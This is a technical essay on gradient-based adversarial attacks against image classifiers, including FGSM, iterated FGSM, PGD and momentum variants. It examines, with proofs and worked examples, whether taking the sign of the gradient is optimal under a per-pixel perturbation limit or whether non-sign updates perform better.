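# The sign operation in gradient attacks: what it discards and whether non-sign updates do better

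## Gradient attacks and the sign step

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start from a clean image that the model classifies correctly, and the adversarial version looks the same to a person. Models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise added, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. Researchers use adversarial images to test how robust a classifier is and to train classifiers that resist them.

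Many methods for making adversarial images follow the gradient of the model's loss. The best-known ones keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount. Critics argue that this wastes information about which pixels matter most.

### The gradient, the limit and clipping

A classifier turns an image x into a probability for each class. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on the true class y. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x), which is near zero when the model gives the true class a probability close to 1 and grows as that probability falls. In training, an optimiser changes the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

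Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y). This gradient has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, or 268,203 entries for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. For small changes to the input, an entry's sign indicates whether increasing that colour value raises or lowers the loss, and its magnitude indicates how fast the loss changes. The raw gradient is this vector with its magnitudes intact.

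The attacker also works under a limit, since otherwise he could simply paint a different picture. The limit in most of this work is the per-pixel limit, or L∞ limit:

$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

No entry may differ from its original value by more than the budget ε, but all entries may differ by that much at once. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, ε = 16 is a common budget for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Papers that use a 0-to-1 scale write the budget as a fraction, such as 8/255.

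*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) based the original argument for the limit on the precision of digital images, which often use 8 bits per pixel and so drop anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently if they differ by less than that. This argument does not justify a budget of 16 levels, which is far larger. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

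Clipping enforces the limit. If δ is the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original, then

$$\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(\delta) = \max(\min(\delta, \varepsilon), -\varepsilon)$$

applies to each entry separately. With ε = 16, a pixel that started at 100 and that an attack has pushed to 120 goes back to 116. The formula of Kurakin and colleagues also keeps values between 0 and 255, so a pixel that started at 250 can rise by only 5.

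### White-box attacks and transfer

In a white-box attack, the attacker computes gradients on the model being attacked. An attack transfers when it fools a different model, whose gradients the attacker never used. The model that supplies the gradients is the source model, and the model under attack is the target model. Papers often call the transfer setting "black-box", but that term also covers attacks that send many queries to the target.

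Transfer attacks work because an image built to fool one network often fools another. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) adopt the usual explanation in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which is that different models learn similar decision boundaries around the same image. The boundaries are not identical, though, so an attack can raise the source model's loss by exploiting a peculiarity that the target lacks. A stronger white-box attack may therefore transfer less well.

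The results are reported as attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that fool the target, and robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A stronger attack has a higher success rate and results in lower robust accuracy.

### Four attacks, and where each takes the sign

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as linear near the image and spends the whole budget in one step:

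$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign operation replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so entries of 0.002 and 0.0000001 both move their pixels by ε. If the loss were linear, no other step within the limit would raise it further. Networks are not linear over that distance, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed, not for the best possible result.

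The single step was still effective in early tests. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an error rate of 99.9% for a shallow classifier of handwritten digits and 89.4% for a deeper network, both at ε = 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. That perturbation limit is about 64 brightness levels, four times the later norm of ε = 16 for photographs, so the figures don't show how well one step works at the smaller limit.

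Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step. In their iterated version, which later papers call I-FGSM, the attacker computes a new gradient at each new image:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

Each iteration recomputes the gradient and takes its sign, and the step size α sets how far every entry moves. The original paper used α = 1 brightness level and ran for the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations. At ε = 16 this is 20 iterations, four more than an entry needs to reach the limit.

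Later work on transfer mostly sets α = ε/T, where T is the number of iterations. T steps of that size cannot add up to more than ε, so clipping to ε has no effect. It also means that an entry reaches the full budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign in every iteration. With ε = 16 and T = 10, each step is 1.6 levels, and an entry that goes up seven times and down three times ends 6.4 levels from where it began.

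Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, differs from this in its starting point and its step size:

$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

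The sign appears in the same place as in I-FGSM. "Projection" means moving a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it, which for a per-pixel limit is clipping. The attacker chooses the step size α freely. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. Without clipping, those steps could change a pixel by up to 14, which exceeds the limit of 8.

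Madry et al. trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does. If they are right, non-sign updates can gain little in white-box attacks. However, the restarts varied only the starting point, not the update rule. The conjecture also concerns only the source model's loss, so non-sign updates could still improve transfer to other models.

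The momentum version, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong and colleagues, who won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition with it. It keeps a running sum of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

At each step of MI-FGSM, the attacker multiplies the old sum of gradients by a decay factor μ, adds the new gradient divided by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), and then takes the sign. The standard setting, μ = 1, gives a plain sum. Gradient magnitudes can therefore affect the direction in which a pixel moves. If the normalised gradient at one pixel is +3, then −1, then −1, in some small unit, I-FGSM moves that pixel up, down and down, while MI-FGSM moves it up three times because the sum stays positive. MI-FGSM still uses a sign step, so every move has length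 α.

Dong and colleagues compared the three transfer attacks on networks of that period. They used Inception-v3 as the source model, with ε = 16 and ten iterations for the iterated attacks. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (white-box) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
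| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Iteration raises white-box success to 100% but lowers transfer to every other model. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower transfer to overfitting, in which I-FGSM climbs into high-loss regions that only the source model has. Momentum roughly doubles transfer without reducing white-box success. They attribute the gain to steadier update directions, but note that these also increase the perturbation's L2 norm, which may itself improve transfer. The larger norm is consistent with the step size α = ε/T, since an entry moves further when its update stops changing sign.

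In 2017 tests, the transfer success of MI-FGSM held up as iterations rose from one to ten. But in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that success can fall sharply with more iterations, which they attribute partly to step sizes that never shrink. They still call I-FGSM and MI-FGSM the de facto standard.

### Add-ons that change the gradient

Several techniques improve transfer by altering the gradient before the attacker takes its sign. Input diversity (DI) randomly resizes and pads the image with probability p before each gradient computation (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*). Translation smoothing (TI) blurs the gradient with a small grid of weights, which approximates averaging the gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019, *Evading Defenses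 to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*). The scaled-copies method (SI) averages the gradient over copies of the image with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4 and so on (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019, *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*). Researchers combine these techniques with one another and with momentum.

Baseline figures for the same attack can differ a good deal between papers. Xie and colleagues also ran MI-FGSM from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 and got 36.6%, compared with 48.8% in the table above. They used ε = 15, steps of one level, more iterations and a different set of images. These settings alone produced a gap of twelve points, which is a reason for caution about gains of a few points over another paper's baseline.

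### Practical reasons for the sign

Raw gradient entries are very small. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) puts the smallest at about 10⁻⁹. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, such an entry would have to be multiplied by nearly four million to move its pixel by one level of an 8-bit image. Taking the sign moves the pixel by a full step instead. FGSM can then use the whole perturbation budget at every pixel in one step, and iterated attacks reach the limit after a few iterations.

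If small gradients were the only problem, multiplying them by a constant would fix it and preserve their relative magnitudes. But the constant is hard to choose. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, searched a grid of raw-gradient step sizes from 1 to beyond 30,000, whereas a range from 0.2ε to 2ε was enough for the sign version. Multiplying the loss by ten makes a raw step ten times larger but leaves a sign step unchanged. The gradient's scale also drifts between iterations of a single attack, which is why MI-FGSM divides by the L1 norm. The only reason Mądry and colleagues give for using the sign is that it "makes the choice of the step size simpler".

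Dividing the gradient by its norm would also remove the loss scale, but the entries within one gradient would still differ in size. A multiplier large enough to move the small entries can push the large ones past ε, where clipping cuts them back.

### The question

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, reports the criticism that the sign operation discards the gradient's amplitude and so may not consistently give the best adversarial examples. Some critics add that it turns the step away from the gradient's direction. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which still uses sign steps with projection, notes that the change they introduce can be of the same order as the step size α, so it need not become negligible relative to the step as α shrinks.

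A fair test of whether using the gradient's magnitudes produces a stronger or more transferable example has to compare sign and non-sign updates under the same perturbation limit and with the same gradient. Attackers already step along the raw gradient under an L2 limit, which caps the overall length of the perturbation, and *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) distinguishes its proposal, which keeps the per-pixel limit, from these attacks. Momentum, DI, TI and SI all change the gradient used in the step, so they also have to be the same for both updates.

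## Why the sign is the best linear step under a per-pixel limit

The case for the sign rests on a short proof about linear losses. Suppose the loss were exactly linear around the image x, with gradient g. A perturbation δ would then raise the loss by

$$g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

This inner product is the first-order gain of δ. For a real network it is only an estimate, which gets more accurate as δ gets smaller.

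### The proof

The attacker wants the largest gain with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry. No term gᵢδᵢ can exceed |gᵢ| times |δᵢ|, and |δᵢ| cannot exceed ε, so

$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1$$

Setting δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ) turns both inequalities into equalities, so the sign step reaches the bound. It is the only step that does, apart from steps that differ only at entries where the gradient is exactly zero, which can take any value within the limit.

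The best step doesn't depend on the gradient's magnitudes because the per-pixel limit applies to each pixel separately. Moving one pixel less doesn't allow another to move more, so even a pixel with a tiny gradient should move by the full amount, though this adds little to the loss. The magnitudes affect only how much the loss rises.

The same argument holds when pixels must also stay within the valid brightness range. Near either end of that range, a pixel's allowed interval is shorter on one side, but the best value is still the end of the interval in the direction of the gradient's sign.

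Goodfellow and colleagues used this result to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear model has n weights with average magnitude m, the sign step changes its output by εmn. The change grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. MIT's *lecture 11* derives the same gain for linear regression.

The sign step is also exactly optimal for two-class logistic regression, even though its loss is curved. The loss depends on the image only through one linear score, so the step that moves the score furthest toward the wrong class also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% on clean images to 99%. With more than two classes, the sign step is no longer exactly optimal, because a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every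 class.

### A limit on Euclidean length

Now replace the per-pixel limit with a limit on Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$g \cdot \delta \;\le\; \|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; r\|g\|_2$$

with equality when δ = r·g/‖g‖₂. The best step is the raw gradient, scaled to length r. All entries now share one budget, and moving an entry by δᵢ uses up δᵢ² of the r² available. The attacker should therefore spend more where the gradient is larger.

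For example, if the gradient is g = (6, 3, −2) and ε = 1, the sign step has Euclidean length √3. The fair Euclidean comparison is therefore with a raw gradient step of the same length.

| Step | Perturbation | First-order gain | Within the per-pixel limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (1, 1, −1) | 11.0 | Yes |
| Raw gradient, same Euclidean length | (1.48, 0.74, −0.49) | 12.1 | No |
| The same step after clipping | (1, 0.74, −0.49) | 9.2 | Yes |
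| Raw gradient, shrunk to fit | (1, 0.50, −0.33) | 8.2 | Yes |

The raw gradient does better only while its first entry exceeds the per-pixel limit. A larger multiplier before clipping would push more entries to the limit and raise the gain again. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that the clipped raw gradient step becomes the sign step as the multiplier grows without bound.

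### Dual norms and steepest ascent

The two results are cases of one rule. A norm is a way of measuring the size of a vector, and every norm has a dual norm:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} g \cdot \delta$$

The dual norm of g is the largest first-order gain from a step of size 1. Steepest ascent under a norm means taking the step that achieves this gain. The dual of the L∞ norm is the L1 norm, which is why ‖g‖₁ appeared in the first proof. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

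*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) sets out this framework for minimising a function. Its steepest-descent version multiplies the sign step by ‖g‖₁, so the step shrinks as the function flattens out and the method converges with a constant step size. The usual attacks leave out this factor, so every entry moves by α however flat the loss is.

Between the sign and the raw gradient lies a continuous family of steps. Let the limit be ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ, and let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. The best linear step is then

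$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \cdot \frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}}$$

Lyu, Huang and Liang published this formula in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015), a year after FGSM. Roth and colleagues prove it with Hölder's inequality, g·δ ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ‖g‖_q, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, equality requires |δᵢ|ᵖ to be proportional to |gᵢ|^q. This makes |δᵢ| proportional to |gᵢ|^(q/p), where q/p = q − 1. The formula's denominator scales the step to size ε. Roth and colleagues treat p = 1 and p = ∞ separately.

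For the example gradient (6, 3, −2), with the largest entry of each step scaled to 1, the family looks like this:

| Limit | q | Exponent q − 1 | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (per-pixel) | 1 | 0 | (1, 1, −1) |
| L4 | 4/3 | 1/3 | (1, 0.79, −0.69) |
| L2 (Euclidean) | 2 | 1 | (1, 0.50, −0.33) |
| L4/3 | 4 | 3 | (1, 0.13, −0.04) |
| L1 | ∞ | ∞ | (1, 0, 0) |

Under an L4 limit, a pixel whose gradient is 100 times smaller than the largest changes about a fifth as much as the pixel with the largest gradient. Under an L2 limit, it changes a hundredth as much. An L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker puts the whole change into the pixel with the largest gradient.

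Roth and colleagues write PGD as taking the best linear step for the chosen norm, then projecting back into the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues likewise describe adding the sign as taking gradient steps "in the ℓ∞ norm". *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) applies the same framework outside attacks, treating gradient descent, sign descent and spectral descent as steepest descent under three norms. Spectral descent updates a whole weight matrix and sets all the non-zero singular values of its gradient to 1, roughly as the sign sets the size of each non-zero entry to 1.

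### What "inaccurate" can mean

The gradient is the direction of fastest increase only when step size is measured by Euclidean length. Under a per-pixel limit, that direction is the sign of the gradient, so whether a step is inaccurate depends on the limit being used.

For a linear loss under a per-pixel limit, the best step in two dimensions is always one of the eight directions the sign allows. Critics of the sign often keep this limit but judge the direction by Euclidean standards. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) objects that the sign allows only those eight directions. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* grants that the sign is a good choice under this limit if the loss is linear, but then compares steps of equal Euclidean length.

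Lyu and colleagues thought the per-pixel limit unnatural for training because it amounts to penalising the L1 norm of the gradient, which treats some directions differently from others. They preferred an L2 limit (p = 2). Their objection is a reason to change the limit, but it doesn't give an attacker who must respect the per-pixel limit a reason to drop the sign.

### Repeated sign steps on a linear loss

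The proof so far concerns one step, whereas most attacks take several. If the loss is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so I-FGSM takes the same step each time. With α = ε/T, the perturbation after T iterations is

$$\delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g) = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The perturbations that satisfy the per-pixel limit ε form a box. If the loss is linear with gradient g, the corner ε·sign(g) increases it the most, and FGSM reaches that corner in one step. MI-FGSM ends at the same corner because its accumulated gradient is a sum of positive multiples of g, which has the same signs as g.

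PGD needs more travel because it starts at a random point. An entry that starts at −ε and should end at +ε has to move 2ε. In one test on handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, so each entry could move at most 0.4, while some needed to move nearly 0.6. On a linear loss, ignoring the limits of the pixel range, about a third of the entries would stop short, and the attack would lose about 11% of the possible gain on average. Their run with 100 steps allowed enough travel, and the accuracy of an adversarially trained network was 91.8%, compared with 93.2% in the 40-step run. Extra steps also help on a curved loss, so the difference may not be due to the shortage of travel.

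A non-sign update can at best match the sign update on a linear loss. Ten raw gradient steps on the example gradient, scaled so that each moves the first entry by 0.1, end at (1, 0.5, −0.33) with a gain of 8.2. With steps three times as large and clipping, all three entries reach the limit and the gain is 11, the same as for the sign. The steps have to be large enough for the entry with the smallest gradient to reach the limit, and in real gradients the smallest entry is very small.

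A non-sign update can therefore win only through curvature, through gradients whose signs change between steps, or through transfer to another model.

### Curvature

Networks are not linear. Many consist of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The class scores of such a network are exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space, but the box of allowed perturbations may not fit inside one region.

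The smoothness condition of Balles and colleagues makes it possible to say how much curvature a non-sign step needs. Let L∞ be a constant such that moving every entry by at most s changes the gradient by at most L∞·s, measured in the L1 norm. Applying their quadratic bound to the sign step and to any other allowed perturbation δ gives

$$J(x+\delta) - J(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)) \;\le\; L_\infty \varepsilon^2 - \left(\varepsilon\|g\|_1 - g\cdot\delta\right)$$

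The bracket is the shortfall in first-order gain from using δ instead of the sign step. δ can beat the sign step only if this shortfall is less than L∞ε², the allowance for curvature. For a step of a given shape, halving ε halves the shortfall but quarters the allowance, so the sign step becomes harder to beat as ε shrinks.

Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε the loss is often linear enough that FGSM finds examples close to those of PGD. As ε grew, the perturbations correlated less with the gradient at the clean image, and some had a negative inner product with it. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 classifier with FGSM at budgets from 2 to 128 brightness levels. Accuracy fell by half at the smallest budgets and then stayed about the same until ε = 32. If the loss were linear, the gain would have grown sixteenfold from ε = 2 to ε = 32. So the optimality proof is a weak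 guide to what a single step does to a normally trained network at the common budget of 16.

Curvature does not automatically favour the raw gradient, however. Balles and colleagues compared the improvement that each method guarantees per step on a smooth function of d variables, using the scaled version of the sign step. The ratio of the sign's guarantee to the raw gradient's is

$$R = \frac{\|g\|_1^2}{d\,\|g\|_2^2} \cdot \frac{d\,L_2}{L_\infty}$$

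where L₂ is the Euclidean counterpart of L∞. The first factor measures how evenly the gradient spreads over its entries. It is 1 if all magnitudes are equal and 1/d if only one entry is non-zero; for (6, 3, −2) it is 0.82. The second factor is large when the curvature is strong in a few directions and weak in most, and when those directions line up with single variables. In tests on artificial quadratic functions, the sign did better when both conditions held. The raw gradient did far better when the curvature was similar in all directions and did not line up with the variables.

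Other researchers have found both conditions in neural network training, where the variables are weights. An attacker changes pixels, and the curvature of the loss with respect to pixels could be quite different. The comparison also has no box or clipping. It is a reason to doubt any general claim that magnitudes help on curved losses, but it does not establish whether they help in attacks.

### Choosing each step in an iterated attack

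An iterative attack only has to keep the total perturbation within ε. The attacker chooses whether to also limit each entry's change to α per iteration, and the sign is the best linear step only under that limit. The attacker could instead limit the Euclidean length of each step, move along the raw gradient, and still clip the total to ε. The proof that the sign is best for a single step does not rule this out.

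The difference matters when a gradient entry changes sign between iterations, because the sign discards how large the opposing gradients are. Suppose one entry alternates between +5 and −0.1 for ten iterations, with ε = 16 and α = 1.6. I-FGSM moves the pixel up five times and down five times, so it ends where it began. A raw gradient update scaled to move the pixel by 1.6 when the entry is +5 moves it down by only 0.032 when the entry is −0.1, so the pixel ends about 7.8 levels higher.

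Momentum can recover the same information. If the gradient's L1 norm stays constant, MI-FGSM with μ = 1 takes ten upward steps on this pixel, reaching the full 16 levels. So a method that beats I-FGSM in such a case may not beat MI-FGSM.

### When the loss belongs to another model

A transfer attack tries to increase the target model's loss, which has its own gradient h. If that loss is linear, a perturbation δ increases it by h·δ, and the best step would be ε·sign(h), but the attacker has only the source model's gradient g.

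Take g = (6, 3, −2) again, with ε = 1, and suppose the target's gradient is h = (5, 2, 3). The two gradients have opposite signs in the third entry, where the source gradient is smallest. The sign step gains 5 + 2 − 3 = 4 on the target, while the raw gradient step, scaled down to fit the per-pixel limit, gains 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. The raw gradient step gains more because it moves less in the entry where the source gradient has the wrong sign for the target.

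If the third entry of h were −3, the sign step would do better, 10 to 7. Small source entries therefore have to have the wrong sign often before taking smaller steps along them helps. In this example, with the other two entries fixed, the raw gradient does better on average only if the source and target differ in the sign of the third entry more than three times in four. If each source entry is more likely than not to have the same sign as the target's, and the size of the target's entry doesn't depend on whether the signs match, the sign step still has the highest expected first-order gain on the target.

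## The argument that the sign points the wrong way

The sign step has the largest first-order gain under a per-pixel limit, but it usually does not point along the gradient. In 2021 several researchers argued that this difference in direction makes sign attacks weaker. Cheng, Song and colleagues developed the argument mathematically in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*. Zhang and colleagues, all of whom also worked on that paper, made a separate argument about transfer. Yuan and colleagues objected that the sign leaves the attacker too few directions.

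### The Taylor expansion

Cheng and colleagues consider an attack of T steps. Let xₜ be the image after t steps, gₜ the raw gradient at that image, and δₜ the change the next step makes. Expanding the loss to first order at every step and adding up the results gives

$$J(x_T, y) = J(x, y) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \delta_t \cdot g_t + \text{remainder}$$

They assume that each step is small enough for the remainder to be negligible. An inner product equals the two vectors' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so

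$$J(x_T, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\delta_t\|_2 \, \|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta_t$$

They then treat the gradient length ‖gₜ‖₂ as the same whichever update the attacker uses, reasoning that the loss is smooth and its gradient does not change rapidly within a small region. Only the length of the step and its cosine with the gradient then depend on the update.

If D is the number of entries, a sign step has length α√D. A raw gradient step rescaled to that length has a cosine of exactly 1, which the sign step reaches only if all gradient entries have the same magnitude. The first-order gains of the two steps therefore satisfy

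$$\alpha \|g\|_1 \;\le\; \alpha \sqrt{D}\, \|g\|_2$$

with the sign step on the left. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the sign is suboptimal. They claim this strictly only for steps that clipping does not change.

The inequality is correct, but it shows that the sign is a poor choice only if these are the right two steps to compare.

### How far the sign turns the step

For a gradient with no zero entries, the cosine between the gradient and its sign is

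$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|g\|_2 \, \|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{D}\,\|g\|_2}$$

The paper's printed version mistakenly puts ‖g‖₂ under the square root too. The cosine is 1 when all magnitudes are equal, and it approaches 1/√D when one entry is far larger than all the others. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, 1/√D is about 0.002, so in principle the sign step could be almost perpendicular to the gradient.

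Real gradients are far from that extreme. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the cosine in high dimensions is close to √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is an angle of 37°. The cosine is lower for distributions with more very large and very small entries, such as the Laplace distribution, which gives 0.71. Cheng and colleagues measured average cosines between 0.59 and 0.63 for I-FGSM on four source models. Zhang and colleagues found 0.64 for the first step of an attack on 1,000 images, using the gradient of three networks combined. In these measurements, taking the sign turns the step by 50° to 54°, which suggests that the entries of image gradients vary more in size than Gaussian entries do.

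The square of this cosine also appears in research on training. *signSGD* (2018) calls it the density of the gradient, and it is the first factor in the comparison by Balles and colleagues. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) cites experiments on vision and language tasks in which ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ stayed close to the order of √D, so the cosine does not shrink towards zero just because there are more variables. Those experiments used gradients with respect to weights, but the cosines measured on images are not close to zero either.

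Researchers who study training do not treat a cosine below 1 between the sign and the gradient as a defect in itself. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) compares sign methods with normalised gradient descent, which rescales the raw gradient to a fixed Euclidean length, much as Cheng and colleagues do. In its theoretical guarantees, sign methods can be faster by a factor of up to the number of variables if the curvature is concentrated in very few of them.

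### A smaller angle with a smaller gain

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-entry gradient, g = (0.5, 0.1). The sign step moves both coordinates by α, at an angle of 33.7° to the gradient. The table compares the sign step with three raw gradient steps, with movements, lengths and gains in multiples of α.

| Step | Movement | Euclidean length | Angle to gradient | First-order gain |
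|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 33.7° | 0.60 |
| Raw gradient, same Euclidean length | (1.39, 0.28) | 1.41 | 0° | 0.72 |
| The same step, capped at α per entry | (1, 0.28) | 1.04 | 4.2° | 0.53 |
| Raw gradient, shrunk to fit the cap | (1, 0.20) | 1.02 | 0° | 0.52 |

A raw gradient step of the same Euclidean length as the sign step gains 20% more, but only by moving the first entry by 1.39α. Among the three steps that move no entry by more than α, those closer in angle to the gradient gain less. The capped step is within about 4° of the gradient but gains 12% less than the sign step because it is much shorter.

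An attacker willing to move the first entry by 1.39α could also take a sign step of that size, which would gain 0.83α. So the raw gradient does better only if the attack is limited by Euclidean length.

*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) repeats the criticism with a more extreme gradient, (0.8, 10⁻⁸). The sign turns this into (1, 1), while the paper's rescaling turns it into (1.46, 0.54), which is much closer to the gradient's direction. But with a cap of 1 per entry, both steps give a gain of 0.8, to within 10⁻⁸, so the closer direction has no practical benefit here.

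The pattern is the same for a gradient with as many entries as an image. Suppose the entries are Gaussian. If the attacker takes a raw gradient step of the same length as the sign step and caps each entry at α, its cosine with the gradient is 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the sign step, but its gain is 14% lower. If the attacker instead shrinks the whole raw step until its largest entry moves by α, the cosine is 1, but the gain is only about a quarter of the sign step's.

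### Equal Euclidean length

These attacks limit only the change to each entry, so comparing steps of equal Euclidean length needs a reason. Cheng and colleagues give only a general one, that the gradient is the direction of fastest increase in Euclidean space.

Curvature could supply a better reason. If the loss bends about equally in all directions, the error of the linear estimate depends on the Euclidean length of the step, so steps of equal length are equally trustworthy. The ratio of guarantees from Balles and colleagues shows how much this requires. With a measured cosine of 0.63, its first factor is 0.63², or 0.40, and the raw gradient has the better guarantee only if

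$$L_\infty > 0.40 \, D L_2$$

where L₂ and L∞ are the curvature constants for Euclidean and per-entry step sizes. L∞ can be anywhere up to D·L₂, so the condition may or may not hold for a given network. The cosine alone cannot decide it.

### Does the gradient stay the same?

The assumption about gradient length is a bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues justify it by saying that the gradient changes little within a small region. If it did not change at all, the loss would be linear, so the sign attack would finish with the largest possible gain and the raw gradient's early advantage would disappear by the end. For example, with g = (0.5, 0.1) and ten steps, the raw gradient attack has gained 5.0α after seven steps, compared with 4.2α for the sign attack. The first entry of its perturbation reaches the limit during the eighth step. After that only the second entry can change, and the attack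 finishes with a gain of 5.3α, compared with 6.0α for the sign attack.

The raw gradient can finish ahead only if the gradient changes direction during the attack. Measurements by Cheng and colleagues suggest that it does. The table gives the average cosine between the steps and the gradient, and the length of the perturbation, for attacks on Inception-v3. The raw gradient versions use two scales. One gives each step the same Euclidean length as the sign step, and the other is usually larger.

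| Attack | Update | Cosine | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Sign | 0.63 | 20.2 |
| Without momentum | Raw gradient, equal length | 0.98 | 18.5 |
| Without momentum | Raw gradient, larger scale | 0.92 | 34.9 |
| MI-FGSM | Sign | 0.64 | 46.1 |
| With momentum | Raw gradient, equal length | 0.82 | 35.9 |
| With momentum | Raw gradient, larger scale | 0.60 | 49.5 |

Cheng and colleagues describe these lengths as averages over the iterations. But a single sign step has the same length with or without momentum, so they appear to be lengths of the whole perturbation. Zhang and colleagues scale pixel values to between −1 and 1. If Cheng and colleagues did the same, the longest perturbation allowed has a length of 65, and I-FGSM's perturbation is less than a third as long.

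If each entry's sign were random and independent at every iteration, ten steps would produce a length of about 20.6, close to the measured 20.2. This is hard to reconcile with a gradient that barely changes. It does not prove that the signs are random, because a mixture of pixels that never reverse and pixels that reverse constantly could produce the same length.

This evidence weakens both sides of the dispute. The proof that the sign is optimal assumes a fixed gradient, so it has little bearing on a ten-step attack in which the gradient keeps reversing. But if the gradient changes that much between iterations, Cheng and colleagues also can't safely drop the remainder from their expansion, so their formula doesn't prove that the raw gradient attack ends with a higher loss. It only supports the rule of thumb that following the local gradient more closely may help.

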